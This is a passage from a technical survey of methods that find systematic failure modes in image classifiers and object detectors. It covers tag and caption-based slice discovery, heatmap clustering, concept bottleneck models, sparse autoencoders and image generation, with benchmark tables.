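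The method also found failures that nobody had planted. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels. An ImageNet classifier often failed on the poorer households' objects, and the keywords included "cave" for wardrobes, "fire" for stoves and "hole" for toilet seats. On ImageNet itself, CLIP mistook ants on flowers for bees, and stethoscopes near babies for pacifiers. Some keywords led to labeling errors rather than model failures. For example, the word "bee" in captions for the class "fly" led to pictures of bees that ImageNet labels as flies.

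Kim and colleagues compared five captioning models. All five produced "man" for misclassified blond people and "forest" for misclassified waterbirds, but only one produced "rainforest" and only one produced "lake". The choice of captioner therefore matters little for large failures and more for finer detail. But a keyword alone gives no error rate and cannot show that a failure requires several attributes at once.

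### From tags to a failing combination

PRIME, the method by Rezaei and colleagues, searches for combinations of attributes that a model fails on. For example, it found that a classifier fails on black apes hanging from branches.

A tagging network called the Recognize Anything Model first lists what it detects in each photo of an ape, such as "black", "hang" and "branch". PRIME drops tags that occur in too few images, which leaves about 100 per class. It then calculates the classifier's accuracy for every combination of up to four tags. These are the accuracies on ape photos that the search had not used:

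| Tags on the photo | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| black | 73.2% |
| hang | 70.1% |
| branch | 69.2% |
| hang, branch | 56.3% |
| hang, black | 56.3% |
| branch, black | 54.7% |
| hang, branch, black | 41.2% |

PRIME reports a combination only if it passes three tests. Enough images must have all the tags, in this case at least 30. Accuracy on them must be at least 30 percentage points below the class average, which was 86.2% for apes. Removing any tag must also raise accuracy, by at least 5 points for a combination of three tags, which keeps irrelevant tags out of the description. In the table, removing "hang" raises accuracy by 13 points and removing either of the others raises it by 15. Unlike Slice Finder, PRIME keeps narrowing a group after it passes.

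Rezaei and colleagues ran the search on Living17, a collection of 88,400 photos in 17 animal classes. The search took under five minutes and found 132 failure modes, 96 of which combined two or more tags. With 100 tags, each class has about four million possible combinations, so some groups could look bad by chance. But about 86% of the failure modes still had an accuracy drop of at least 25 points on new images, so most of them are real patterns.

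A real pattern of failures can come from wrong labels in the dataset rather than from the model. For the class "cat", the failing groups included "zoo", with 50% accuracy, and "bengal tiger, walk", with 29%. Some of these photos may show tigers that the dataset labels as cats. An engineer can use the tags to decide which photos to check.

### Attributes chosen for the task

A general tagging network lists what is in a picture but may omit what makes it difficult. HiBug2 prompts GPT, a language model that also accepts images, for attributes likely to cause errors. The prompts cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, three categories that Chen and colleagues chose after interviewing engineers and studying common errors. HiBug2 has GPT describe how pairs of images differ. For classification, it also has GPT list attributes that could make two similar classes hard to tell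 apart.

GPT then defines a fixed set of values for each attribute and labels every image with one of them. A photo of a van might be labelled "high" for background clutter and "fully visible" for object visibility. The fixed values prevent a problem in HiBug, an earlier version, which mixed wheel shapes and wheel colours under one attribute, "wheel".

Like SliceLine, the search skips all narrower versions of a combination that is too small, here one with fewer than ten images. For combinations of four attributes, this was 510 times faster than checking each one separately.

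Chen and colleagues applied HiBug2 to a standard classifier for five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They counted a group as failing if the classifier's accuracy on it was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy, and found 1,086 such groups defined by three attributes. One consisted of white teddy bears that were not holding anything, which the classifier confused with polar bears. For four models that detect cars and pedestrians, HiBug2 returned between 2,014 and 4,808 groups per model.

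No engineer can investigate thousands of groups, and many of them may have low accuracy only by chance. If a model is right on 80% of images, a random set of ten has a 12% chance of falling to 60% accuracy or lower. PRIME's thresholds on Living17 were 30 images and a gap of 30 points, which reduce the chance to about one in 4,000. Chen and colleagues found that the worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86% on average among the four detectors, which suggests that the failures are not specific to one model. But all four were tested on the same pictures, so a few hard pictures could explain much of the overlap.

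HiBug2 also tries to predict failures that the test images do not cover. One technique takes a failing group and replaces one attribute value with the most similar alternative according to CLIP. Another asks GPT to name difficult combinations without giving it any information about the model. The bear classifier's performance was 7.6% lower on the combinations from CLIP and 18.4% lower on those from GPT. General knowledge about bears was more useful here than the model's known failures, but the CLIP technique did better on the other two tasks, detecting objects and locating people's joints.

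### Sentences instead of tags

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) works with whole sentences instead of separate tags. It needs a classifier, test images and a pool of text, such as captions or radiology reports. The text does not have to describe the same images.

LADDER first learns to convert the classifier's features into the embedding space of a vision-language model. For each class, it averages the converted features of the correctly classified images and subtracts the average for the misclassified ones. It then retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences that best match this difference. These sentences should describe what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack.

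GPT-4o receives the sentences but no images. It suggests attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes several test sentences for each. LADDER scores every image by its similarity to the test sentences and treats images with low scores as lacking the attribute. It reports those images as a failing group if their error rate is at least 10% above that of the class. Ghosh and colleagues put the total cost of the language model at about $28.

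For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and LADDER recovered the familiar drain failure. It estimated that the classifier recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 31% of those without. The 31% figure is probably too low, since Ghosh and colleagues report in their repair experiments that the original classifier's accuracy on patients without drains was 60.3%. One likely reason is that LADDER uses the classifier's own features to decide which images lack a drain. If the classifier misses a drain, LADDER may count it as absent, which moves some of the classifier's errors into the "no drain" group.

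Sentences can express relations that tags cannot. In one set of artificial images, every picture in one class had a yellow box to the left of a red box. LADDER identified the boxes' position as the cue because the captions described their position.

Comparisons between LADDER and Domino, which searches an embedding, have given mixed results. LADDER had a higher precision-at-10 in all of Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Domino scored higher on Waterbirds (1.00 to 0.86) and CelebA (0.90 to 0.85). LADDER scored higher on NICO++, a larger collection with planted correlations between objects and their surroundings, with 0.32 to 0.54 against about 0.25 for Domino.

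### Adding reports and metadata

Some causes of failure are easier to find in the records that accompany an image than in the image itself. Ghosh and colleagues gave LADDER's language model the data stored with each mammogram, such as the patient's age and the scanner settings. The classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones, and by 10 points between two formats for storing brightness. A person looking at the images on a screen would probably never notice the difference in format.

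*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* extends Domino by using a medical vision-language model to embed each X-ray, its written report and its metadata. It concatenates the embeddings and groups the images with Domino's mixture model. To describe a group, it looks for words that are more common in the group's reports and metadata than in those of correctly classified images of the same class.

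The paper tests the framework on chest X-ray classifiers with planted failures, using 100 runs for each type of failure. These are the average precision-at-10 scores:

| Information used | Correlation | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
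| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| All misclassified images, no grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Adding metadata to the image helped with all three types of failure, but adding the report as well did not. Metadata alone scored 0.91 on the rare slice, but this case was easy because the slice consisted of X-rays taken from the side and the metadata records the direction of view. When the failure came from wrong labels, more than half of the metadata-only runs produced no valid group.

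The descriptions were often good clues. They included "tube" and "line" when the failure involved medical devices, and "lateral" when it involved side views. When it involved frontal views, the most distinctive word was "portable", which is only an indirect clue because portable machines usually take frontal X-rays. An engineer without medical knowledge could easily blame the machine instead of the view.

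### Errors on individual objects

An object detector may find one bicycle in a photo and miss another, so a description of the whole photo may not explain the mistake. GH-ESD (first called SliceLens), the method by Zhang and colleagues, examines each object or false detection separately.

It gets its hypotheses from two sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, reads a short description of the task and lists conditions likely to cause errors. A vision-language model also describes objects in a sample of the images, and a language model turns the attributes that recur into further hypotheses. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then checks each hypothesis against each object. GH-ESD converts the raw scores that this model gives to the answers "yes" and "no" into a match between 0 and 1:

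match = e^(score for "yes") ÷ (e^(score for "yes") + e^(score for "no"))

If a hypothesis describes a real failure, errors should become more common as objects match it more closely. GH-ESD sorts the objects with a match above 0.5 and measures how steeply the error rises with the match within a sliding window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this test, while "very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend.

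Picking the steepest of many slopes risks false alarms because a window can contain as few as five objects. Zhang and colleagues partly address this with a second version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation, and it gave almost the same results.

They also built a benchmark, GESD, from about 12,000 public photos. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, and three researchers studied the errors and wrote 42 descriptions of failures, half of them for detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these descriptions. On the detection half, the methods scored as follows, where precision-at-5 and precision-at-20 are the equivalents of precision-at-10 for 5 and 20 examples:

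| Method | Precision-at-5 | Precision-at-10 | Precision-at-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug with GPT-5.2 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The two versions of HiBug2 performed about equally well, so GH-ESD's lead does not come from a better language model. GH-ESD also returned only 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags. Of GH-ESD's hypotheses, 74% matched a failure on the researchers' list, and together they covered 90% of the list. Of HiBug2's combinations, 36% matched, and together they covered 71%.

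These last figures probably favour GH-ESD, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed many of the method's hypotheses and judged which ones matched. The researchers had also written the failures as phrases such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which are hard to express as separate tags.

Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that anticipating every important slice is impractical, so their tool, *VISLIX*, groups a detector's errors before any model describes them. It does this by clustering embeddings of each error and its surroundings. A language model then generates questions about each error for a vision-language model to answer, and summarises the explanations for each group. In one case, a car detector labelled three barrels as a car, and the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle sidecar. Experts can correct the groups and explanations, or type in a suspected failure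 and see how the detector performs on it.

### How much still depends on people

These methods reduce the work of finding failures because a model does the labelling. But the attribute names still come from text that people wrote, so it is harder to claim that the methods remove the need for human-named attributes. The Recognize Anything Model learned its tags from captioned images, and LADDER's sentences about chest X-rays come from radiology reports. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the reports with descriptions from medical vision-language models, LADDER performed worse on chest X-rays.

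The GESD results also raise doubts about whether language models find failures that people would not expect. GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62, almost the same as HiBug2, when it used only the hypotheses that Gemini derived from the task description, but 0.21 when it used only those derived from the images. Most of what it found could therefore have been predicted from a description of the task. Surprising discoveries could not have raised a method's score on the benchmark anyway, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions with correct answers wherever an error matched none of the listed failures. They acknowledge that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

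A failure may also have no obvious name. When Kim and colleagues tested a classifier on images with artificial frost, the keyword was "window", apparently because the pictures looked as if they had been taken through a frosty window. An engineer who read only the keyword might collect more photos of windows instead of frosty images. PRIME's tags can be ambiguous too. The tag "white" on a photo of a fox may refer to the fox or to the background.

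Labelling errors are another problem. Rezaei and colleagues checked the tagging network on 100 photos of butterflies. On average, 87% of its tags were right, and it found 82% of the attributes present. These are good results for single tags, but errors are more likely when tags are combined. If the errors are independent, only 55% of images with three given attributes get all three tags, and about a third of images with all three tags lack at least one of the attributes.

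Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags rarely change a group's average performance. That is reasonable for large groups, but three wrong tags in a group of ten can change the average a lot. Gannamaneni and colleagues simulated the problem with 200,000 artificial records. When more than 80% of the positive labels were right, the search found nearly the same weak groups as with perfect labels. When only 10% to 40% were right, it found only a few of them unless the researchers corrected for the errors.

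Labels are least reliable on unusual images. The captioning model that Kim and colleagues used described chest X-rays with phrases such as "broken nose". Newer models are better, but *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models often make mistakes about counting, spatial relations and viewpoint. If a classifier fails on objects seen from below, labels from a model that cannot recognise that viewpoint will not reveal the failure.

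A labelling model can also give a plausible answer without properly using the picture, as *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) warns. In one of its tests, Gemma-4-26B was right on 69% of 71 cases, about 11 percentage points fewer than three human readers got right by majority vote. The gap narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A model that guesses the usual answer would be least accurate on rare cases, which are the most important ones to find when searching for failures.

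Even correct labels may not explain an error. *CB-SLICE* (2026) objects that language-based explanations come from outside models with no connection to the classifier's internal logic. A captioning model may correctly report "bamboo" in a photo while the classifier is reacting to the colour green.

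## Reading failures from a classifier's internal concepts

*CB-SLICE* supports its objection to outside explanations with an example from CelebA. For one group of misclassified women, Bias-to-Text returned the word "native" and Domino returned "man". An engineer who relied on either word could easily collect the wrong images.

The alternative is to look for the cause inside the classifier. Barlow does this with features from a robust network, which is often a different network from the one being tested. Other researchers have clustered explanations of a classifier's answers, built classifiers that predict named concepts before predicting a class, or trained a second network to split a classifier's activations into separate features.

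### Clustering explanations

Layer-wise relevance propagation explains an answer by giving each pixel a share of the class score. It starts at the score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the relevance of a neuron *j* among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

relevance of neuron *i* = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × relevance of neuron *j*

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is what neuron *i* contributes to neuron *j*. The pixels' shares add up to the class score, and plotting them gives a heatmap.

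Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heatmaps for two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both recognised horses well. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

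Reading thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for each image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, clusters them, and flags classes whose clusters are clearly separated. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse class, SpRAy found four clusters: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in portrait pictures; and tags in landscape pictures. It probably separated the last two because resizing the heatmaps to the same shape puts the tag in a different place in each, which suggests that the clusters depend on where the relevant pixels are rather than what they show.

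SpRAy also found that the neural network had learned to use plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

Like Singla and Feizi's method, SpRAy does not start from errors, so it can find shortcuts that lead to correct answers, such as the tag.

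Heatmaps can also miss shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images and tested whether three types of explanation, including heatmaps, would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested a shortcut in models that had none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may work.

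*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) splits a heatmap into separate heatmaps for the concepts inside the network, which helps show what the highlighted pixels represent. Once a person has spotted a suspicious concept, the method can retrieve other images whose predictions depend on it to identify other classes with the same problem.

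### Predicting concepts before the class

Engineers can also design the classifier so that its reasons are easier to read. A concept bottleneck model, as *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines it, has two parts:

prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The first part, *g*, turns an image *x* into scores for named concepts, such as "bone spurs". The second, *f*, uses only those scores to predict the class, such as the severity of arthritis. The two parts can be trained separately, one after the other, or together. In the paper's tests, all three versions made about as many errors as ordinary networks. Engineers can also intervene, which means overwriting a concept score to see how the prediction changes.

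CB-SLICE uses interventions to trace errors to concepts. It first measures how strongly each prediction depends on each concept. If *c* is the model's probability that a concept is present, the score is

influence = (1 − *c*) × *D*(prediction with the concept set to 0, original prediction) + *c* × *D*(prediction with the concept set to 1, original prediction)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a model gives a bird a 70% probability of being a waterbird and an 80% probability of being medium-sized. Setting "medium size" to 0 lowers the waterbird probability to 30%, and setting it to 1 raises it to 80%. The influence is 0.2 × 0.339 + 0.8 × 0.026, or about 0.09. A concept that does not affect the prediction has zero influence.

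CB-SLICE averages these scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the concepts with the highest averages. A high score shows that the prediction is sensitive to a concept, but not that the model got the concept wrong.

CB-SLICE then groups the misclassified images by their scores on the remaining concepts. Like Domino, it uses a mixture model and encourages the images in a group to share the same mistake. But the shared mistake is about a concept rather than a class, so a group might consist of small birds that the classifier labels as medium-sized.

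To describe a group, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and measures how much this alters the probability that an image belongs to the group. The description lists the concepts with the largest effects, along with the model's prediction of whether each is present. These predictions can be checked against the concept labels.

*CB-SLICE* compares the method with four other slice discovery methods and with *k*-means, an ordinary clustering algorithm, on datasets with known failures. MetaShift contains cats, usually indoors, and dogs, usually outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. These are the precision-at-10 scores for concept bottleneck models whose two parts were trained one after the other:

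| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| *k*-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE's groups were also purer. On Waterbirds, 70% of the images in its matching groups belonged to the known failing slices, compared with 17% for Domino.

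However, CB-SLICE had an important advantage in all four tests because its concept list included the attributes that define the failing slices. For Waterbirds, the list contained the background as well as 112 annotations of birds' parts. For MNIST-Sum, where the failure involved pairs of ones that were not red, it contained "red". The comparison therefore shows that CB-SLICE works well when the cause of a failure is on the list, but it gives little evidence about failures with unlisted causes.

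Even so, a list of concepts can reveal a failure that its creators did not expect. The model in this test classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly, so the background, which researchers usually blame for errors on Waterbirds, does not fully explain its mistakes. CB-SLICE found a group of landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, and the share is close to 100% among those pictured with a lake in the background. An engineer who knew only about the background would probably collect more images of landbirds on water without considering the birds' size.

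Some groups need a different repair because the model predicts all the main concepts correctly but still gets the class wrong. This tends to happen when a combination of concepts is rare in training. In CelebA, where the model classified people as men or women, one such group was blond men without a big nose. Blond hair without a big nose appeared in about 1.5% of the male images and about 22% of the female images. The repair is to add examples of blond men without a big nose rather than to improve recognition of hair or noses.

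CB-SLICE groups only misclassified images, so engineers still have to measure the error rate on all images that fit a description. They also need a concept bottleneck model. A hospital that uses an ordinary network would have to train a new model or add a bottleneck to the existing one, and the resulting model may fail differently from the original.

The concept scores may also not measure what their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used explanation methods to check what the scores respond to, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. If "medium size" partly measures something else, such as the background, the explanation of the Waterbirds errors could be wrong. But Margeloiu's evidence also depends on after-the-fact explanations, which Adebayo and colleagues found unreliable for a related purpose.

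*Discover-then-Name* (2024) avoids a handwritten list by finding the concepts first and naming them afterwards. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's features, names each one with the best-matching word in a large vocabulary, and then trains a concept bottleneck model on the results. The vocabulary still limits the names, but nobody has to choose the concepts in advance or label images for them.

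### Splitting activations into sparse features

A single number in a network's embedding often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It takes a list of activations *x*, converts it into a longer list *z* in which most entries are zero, and reconstructs the original from that list:

*z* = max(0, *Ax* + *a*)

*x*′ = *Bz* + *b*

Training chooses the matrices *A* and *B* and the constants *a* and *b* to minimise

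loss = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The weight λ balances the two. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*. Both versions use few features per image, on the assumption that a large image collection contains thousands of concepts but any one picture contains only a few. People interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

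Tests on vision models suggest that some of these features are meaningful. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and checked whether their features matched broader categories in ImageNet's hierarchy, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Of the autoencoders' 491,520 features, 479 matched a category almost perfectly. Six of 491,520 random directions did, and none of DINOv2's own 61,440 features. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that sparse features from a newer version, DINOv3, matched labelled concepts in photographs better than *k*-means or principal component analysis on almost all measures.

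The features can reveal shortcuts too. *BlueGlass* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on an object detector and found a feature that responds strongly to hands. When this feature was active, the detector sometimes reported a knife or a mobile phone that was absent or hard to make out. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate this search by mapping how concepts inside a vision transformer relate to one another. It looks for concepts that the network links to a class but that rarely appear with it in less biased images. Its examples include hummingbirds and freight cars, for which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found harmful features.

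*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) predicts whether CLIP and similar models will misclassify an image. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's activations into 49,152 features, keeps the 300 most active for each image, and passes them to a small network. This network predicts whether CLIP is right and, if not, whether the error involves an ordinary image, a corrupted one (with added blur or noise, for example) or a deliberate attack. Ma and colleagues first train the autoencoder without information about errors, then the small network, and finally both together.

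On ImageNet, FailSAE distinguished correct answers from errors with an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.776 for the best of four other methods. The AUC was 0.646 without a sparse autoencoder and 0.702 with one that had not been trained on errors. Most of the improvement therefore came from adjusting the features to predict errors rather than from splitting the activations into features.

Ma and colleagues also compared the 1,000 features most often active in correct predictions with the 1,000 most often active in incorrect ones. When CLIP was right, 703 were specific to particular classes, compared with 586 when it misclassified ordinary images, where the rest were ambiguous or related to style. When CLIP failed on corrupted pictures of triumphal arches, a feature for the underside of an arch was no longer among the most active features for that class.

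FailSAE helps explain what changes inside CLIP when it fails, but it predicts errors one image at a time and does not return slices or a list of failure modes. Many of its features are also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues inspected the 2,458 features with the highest average activation and found that the top images shared a class-related concept for only 25.5% of them, up from 18.6% without training on errors.

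### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when people do not know which concept they are looking for. Their evidence comes mostly from text. On 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers using sparse features did no better than those using a language model's activations directly. But sparse features worked well for finding what makes news headlines popular. Researchers trained an autoencoder on headline embeddings, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives.

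The same steps could find failure modes by predicting a classifier's errors instead of a headline's popularity. Barlow already works much like this. Peng and colleagues point out that an unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of search, because once it has suggested a concept, people can label examples for that concept directly and check whether the pattern is real. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, requires someone to specify the concepts before training.

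An autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations may not find the features behind an error. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) amplified all of an image's active sparse features in CLIP, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, from 64.0% to 68.1%. Amplifying features selected with the correct labels of similar images raised it to 85.4%. They conclude that the features that matter for reconstruction are often not the ones that matter for the task. However, using the same labels without a sparse autoencoder gave 84.1%, so most of the gain from selecting features came from the labels.

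### Whether the features are real and reproducible

If a feature reflects something the classifier uses, it should reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder, but on vision models this often does not happen. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) retrained an autoencoder on DINOv2, changing only the random starting values. It matched the features from different runs as well as possible and found an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical. The paper interprets this as roughly half the concepts surviving, although many partial matches could produce the same average. *FaCT* (2025) reports higher scores of 0.76 and 0.70 for two layers of another vision network, but it changed the number of active features between runs as well as the starting values.

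Fel and colleagues propose a fix that builds each feature's direction as a weighted average of real data points. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the fix appeared to work only because every run began with the same directions. When they used different random starting points on a language model, runs with the fix ended about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for a standard autoencoder. They also found that the similarity measure overstates how alike DINOv2's starting directions are unless one first subtracts the average activation.

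Studies of language models also give reasons for caution. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features recurred across runs on Llama 3 8B. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) explains this instability mathematically and proposes a more stable design. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with partly random, frozen weights came within 3–8% of fully trained ones at detecting concepts from small sets of features. A feature's apparent meaning therefore doesn't prove that training discovered it.

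Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features matter little individually, but together they reflect patterns that recur across runs, though each run divides those patterns up differently.

A statistical test can help separate useful features from coincidences. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) gave each of 512 features from a small language model an artificial copy with similar correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the answer. A feature passed if it predicted the sentiment of film reviews clearly better than its copy. With the expected share of false discoveries limited to 10%, 129 features passed. The other 383 may be noise, but they may also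 represent something other than sentiment or have effects too weak to detect. This was one small experiment, but engineers could apply the same test to features that seem to predict a vision model's errors.

Differences in an autoencoder's features between training runs matter most when a search finds no failures, because another run might produce a feature that suggests one. A failure confirmed on new images is real even if the feature that suggested it never appears again. Engineers can reduce the risk of missing failures by training several autoencoders and combining the candidates.

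## Generating images to find failures absent from the test set

However the attributes are chosen, a search through a fixed test set can only find failures that occur in its images. If one in a thousand minivan images shows an orange minivan in snow, there is a 95% chance that ImageNet's 50 validation images of minivans include none, and the roughly 1,300 training images would probably include only one or two. HiBug2 can predict which unseen combinations of attributes are likely to cause failures, but testing those predictions requires images of the combinations.

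Engineers can get images that the test set lacks by generating them from text prompts or by taking them from a much larger collection of photographs.

### Starting from the class name

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) presents a method that searches for failures without a predefined list of attributes. Like PRIME, the method compares a group's failure rate with the average for its class.

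To find failures on flies, the method first uses the image generator Imagen to produce many images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The baseline failure rate is the share of these images that the classifier gets wrong. An image counts as wrong only if none of the classifier's top three answers is the right class or a closely related one.

The program then groups the misclassified images by wrong answer and by similarity. A captioning model, Flamingo, describes them in short sentences, and the program keeps the sentences that best fit each group. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a yellow flower and a green background.

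The caption is still only a hypothesis. To test it, the program uses Imagen to generate new images from the caption and compares their failure rate with the baseline. It also tests each sentence separately and drops adjectives to find which detail matters. For flies, the sentence "it is on a flower" was enough to raise the failure rate.

These are the results for a standard ResNet-50 on three classes, for which Wiles and colleagues picked the wrong answer to investigate by hand:

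| Class and added detail | Any clear mistake, plain prompt | Any clear mistake, with detail | Wrong answer investigated | Its rate, plain prompt | Its rate, with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% | 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

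The network is 3,721 times as likely to call a crayfish a chain-link fence when the crayfish is in a net, mainly because the starting rate is tiny. Clear mistakes of any kind become about seven times as common, which is a better guide to how much the failure matters. Measuring tiny rates also takes many images. The team generated images until the network had made the mistake on 20 of them, which took 9.1 million images in the case of Persian cats.

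A wider run covered 36 more pairs, each matching a true class with a wrong answer. The network mistook 7.4% of flying robins for hummingbirds, compared with 0.003% of robins in general. It also mistook 18% of jeeps parked in snow for snowplows, and 42% of white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs.

There is some evidence that these failures carry over to real photographs, but the counts are too small to prove much. Wiles and colleagues used Google Image Search to collect 30 photographs each of flies, flies on flowers, crayfish, and crayfish with nets. The network labeled two of the flies on flowers as bees, and none of the other flies. It labeled four of the crayfish with nets as "chain-link fence", and none of the other crayfish. If four errors fell at random among the 60 crayfish photographs, all four would be in the group with nets about 6% of the time.

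They then downloaded about 100 photographs for each prompt in the wider run and tested five ResNet-50s on them. For six of the 36 pairs, the added detail made the mistake more common. For example, the rate at which robins were mistaken for hummingbirds rose from 1.1% to 10.3%. For the other 30 pairs, the networks never made the mistake, with or without the detail. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs. That is plausible for mistakes that occurred on only 1% or 2% of generated images. But the networks mistook 42% of the generated white feather boas for dogs, so even a dozen photographs should have produced some errors. Either the search results rarely fitted the description, or the generated boas looked more like dogs than real ones do.

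The search can also miss failures on images that the generator rarely produces unless asked. When the team asked for Persian cats walking in snow, the network made clear mistakes on 8.15% of the images, about 13 times the rate for the green backgrounds that the automatic search had found. The generator can also overproduce rare images. About 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, compared with about one in 10,000 real crayfish, so a search could focus on a failure that hardly ever occurs in practice.

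### Searching a set of prompts

Naming the conditions in the prompt makes an image generator produce rare combinations, such as cats in snow, more often. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) tested this on 100 combinations of car colour, car type and background. They generated 40,000 images with prompts that named the combinations and another 40,000 with a prompt that asked only for a car. Every combination made up at least 0.5% of the first set, but at least one made up less than 0.01% of the second.

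PromptAttack starts from an operational design domain that experts define. For minivans, the domain had five dimensions (viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background), which gave 18,720 combinations. PromptAttack tests a subset in which every possible trio of values from different dimensions appears at least once. A single prompt with five values covers ten trios, so 1,230 prompts were enough. At 16 images per prompt, that is about 20,000 images instead of 300,000.

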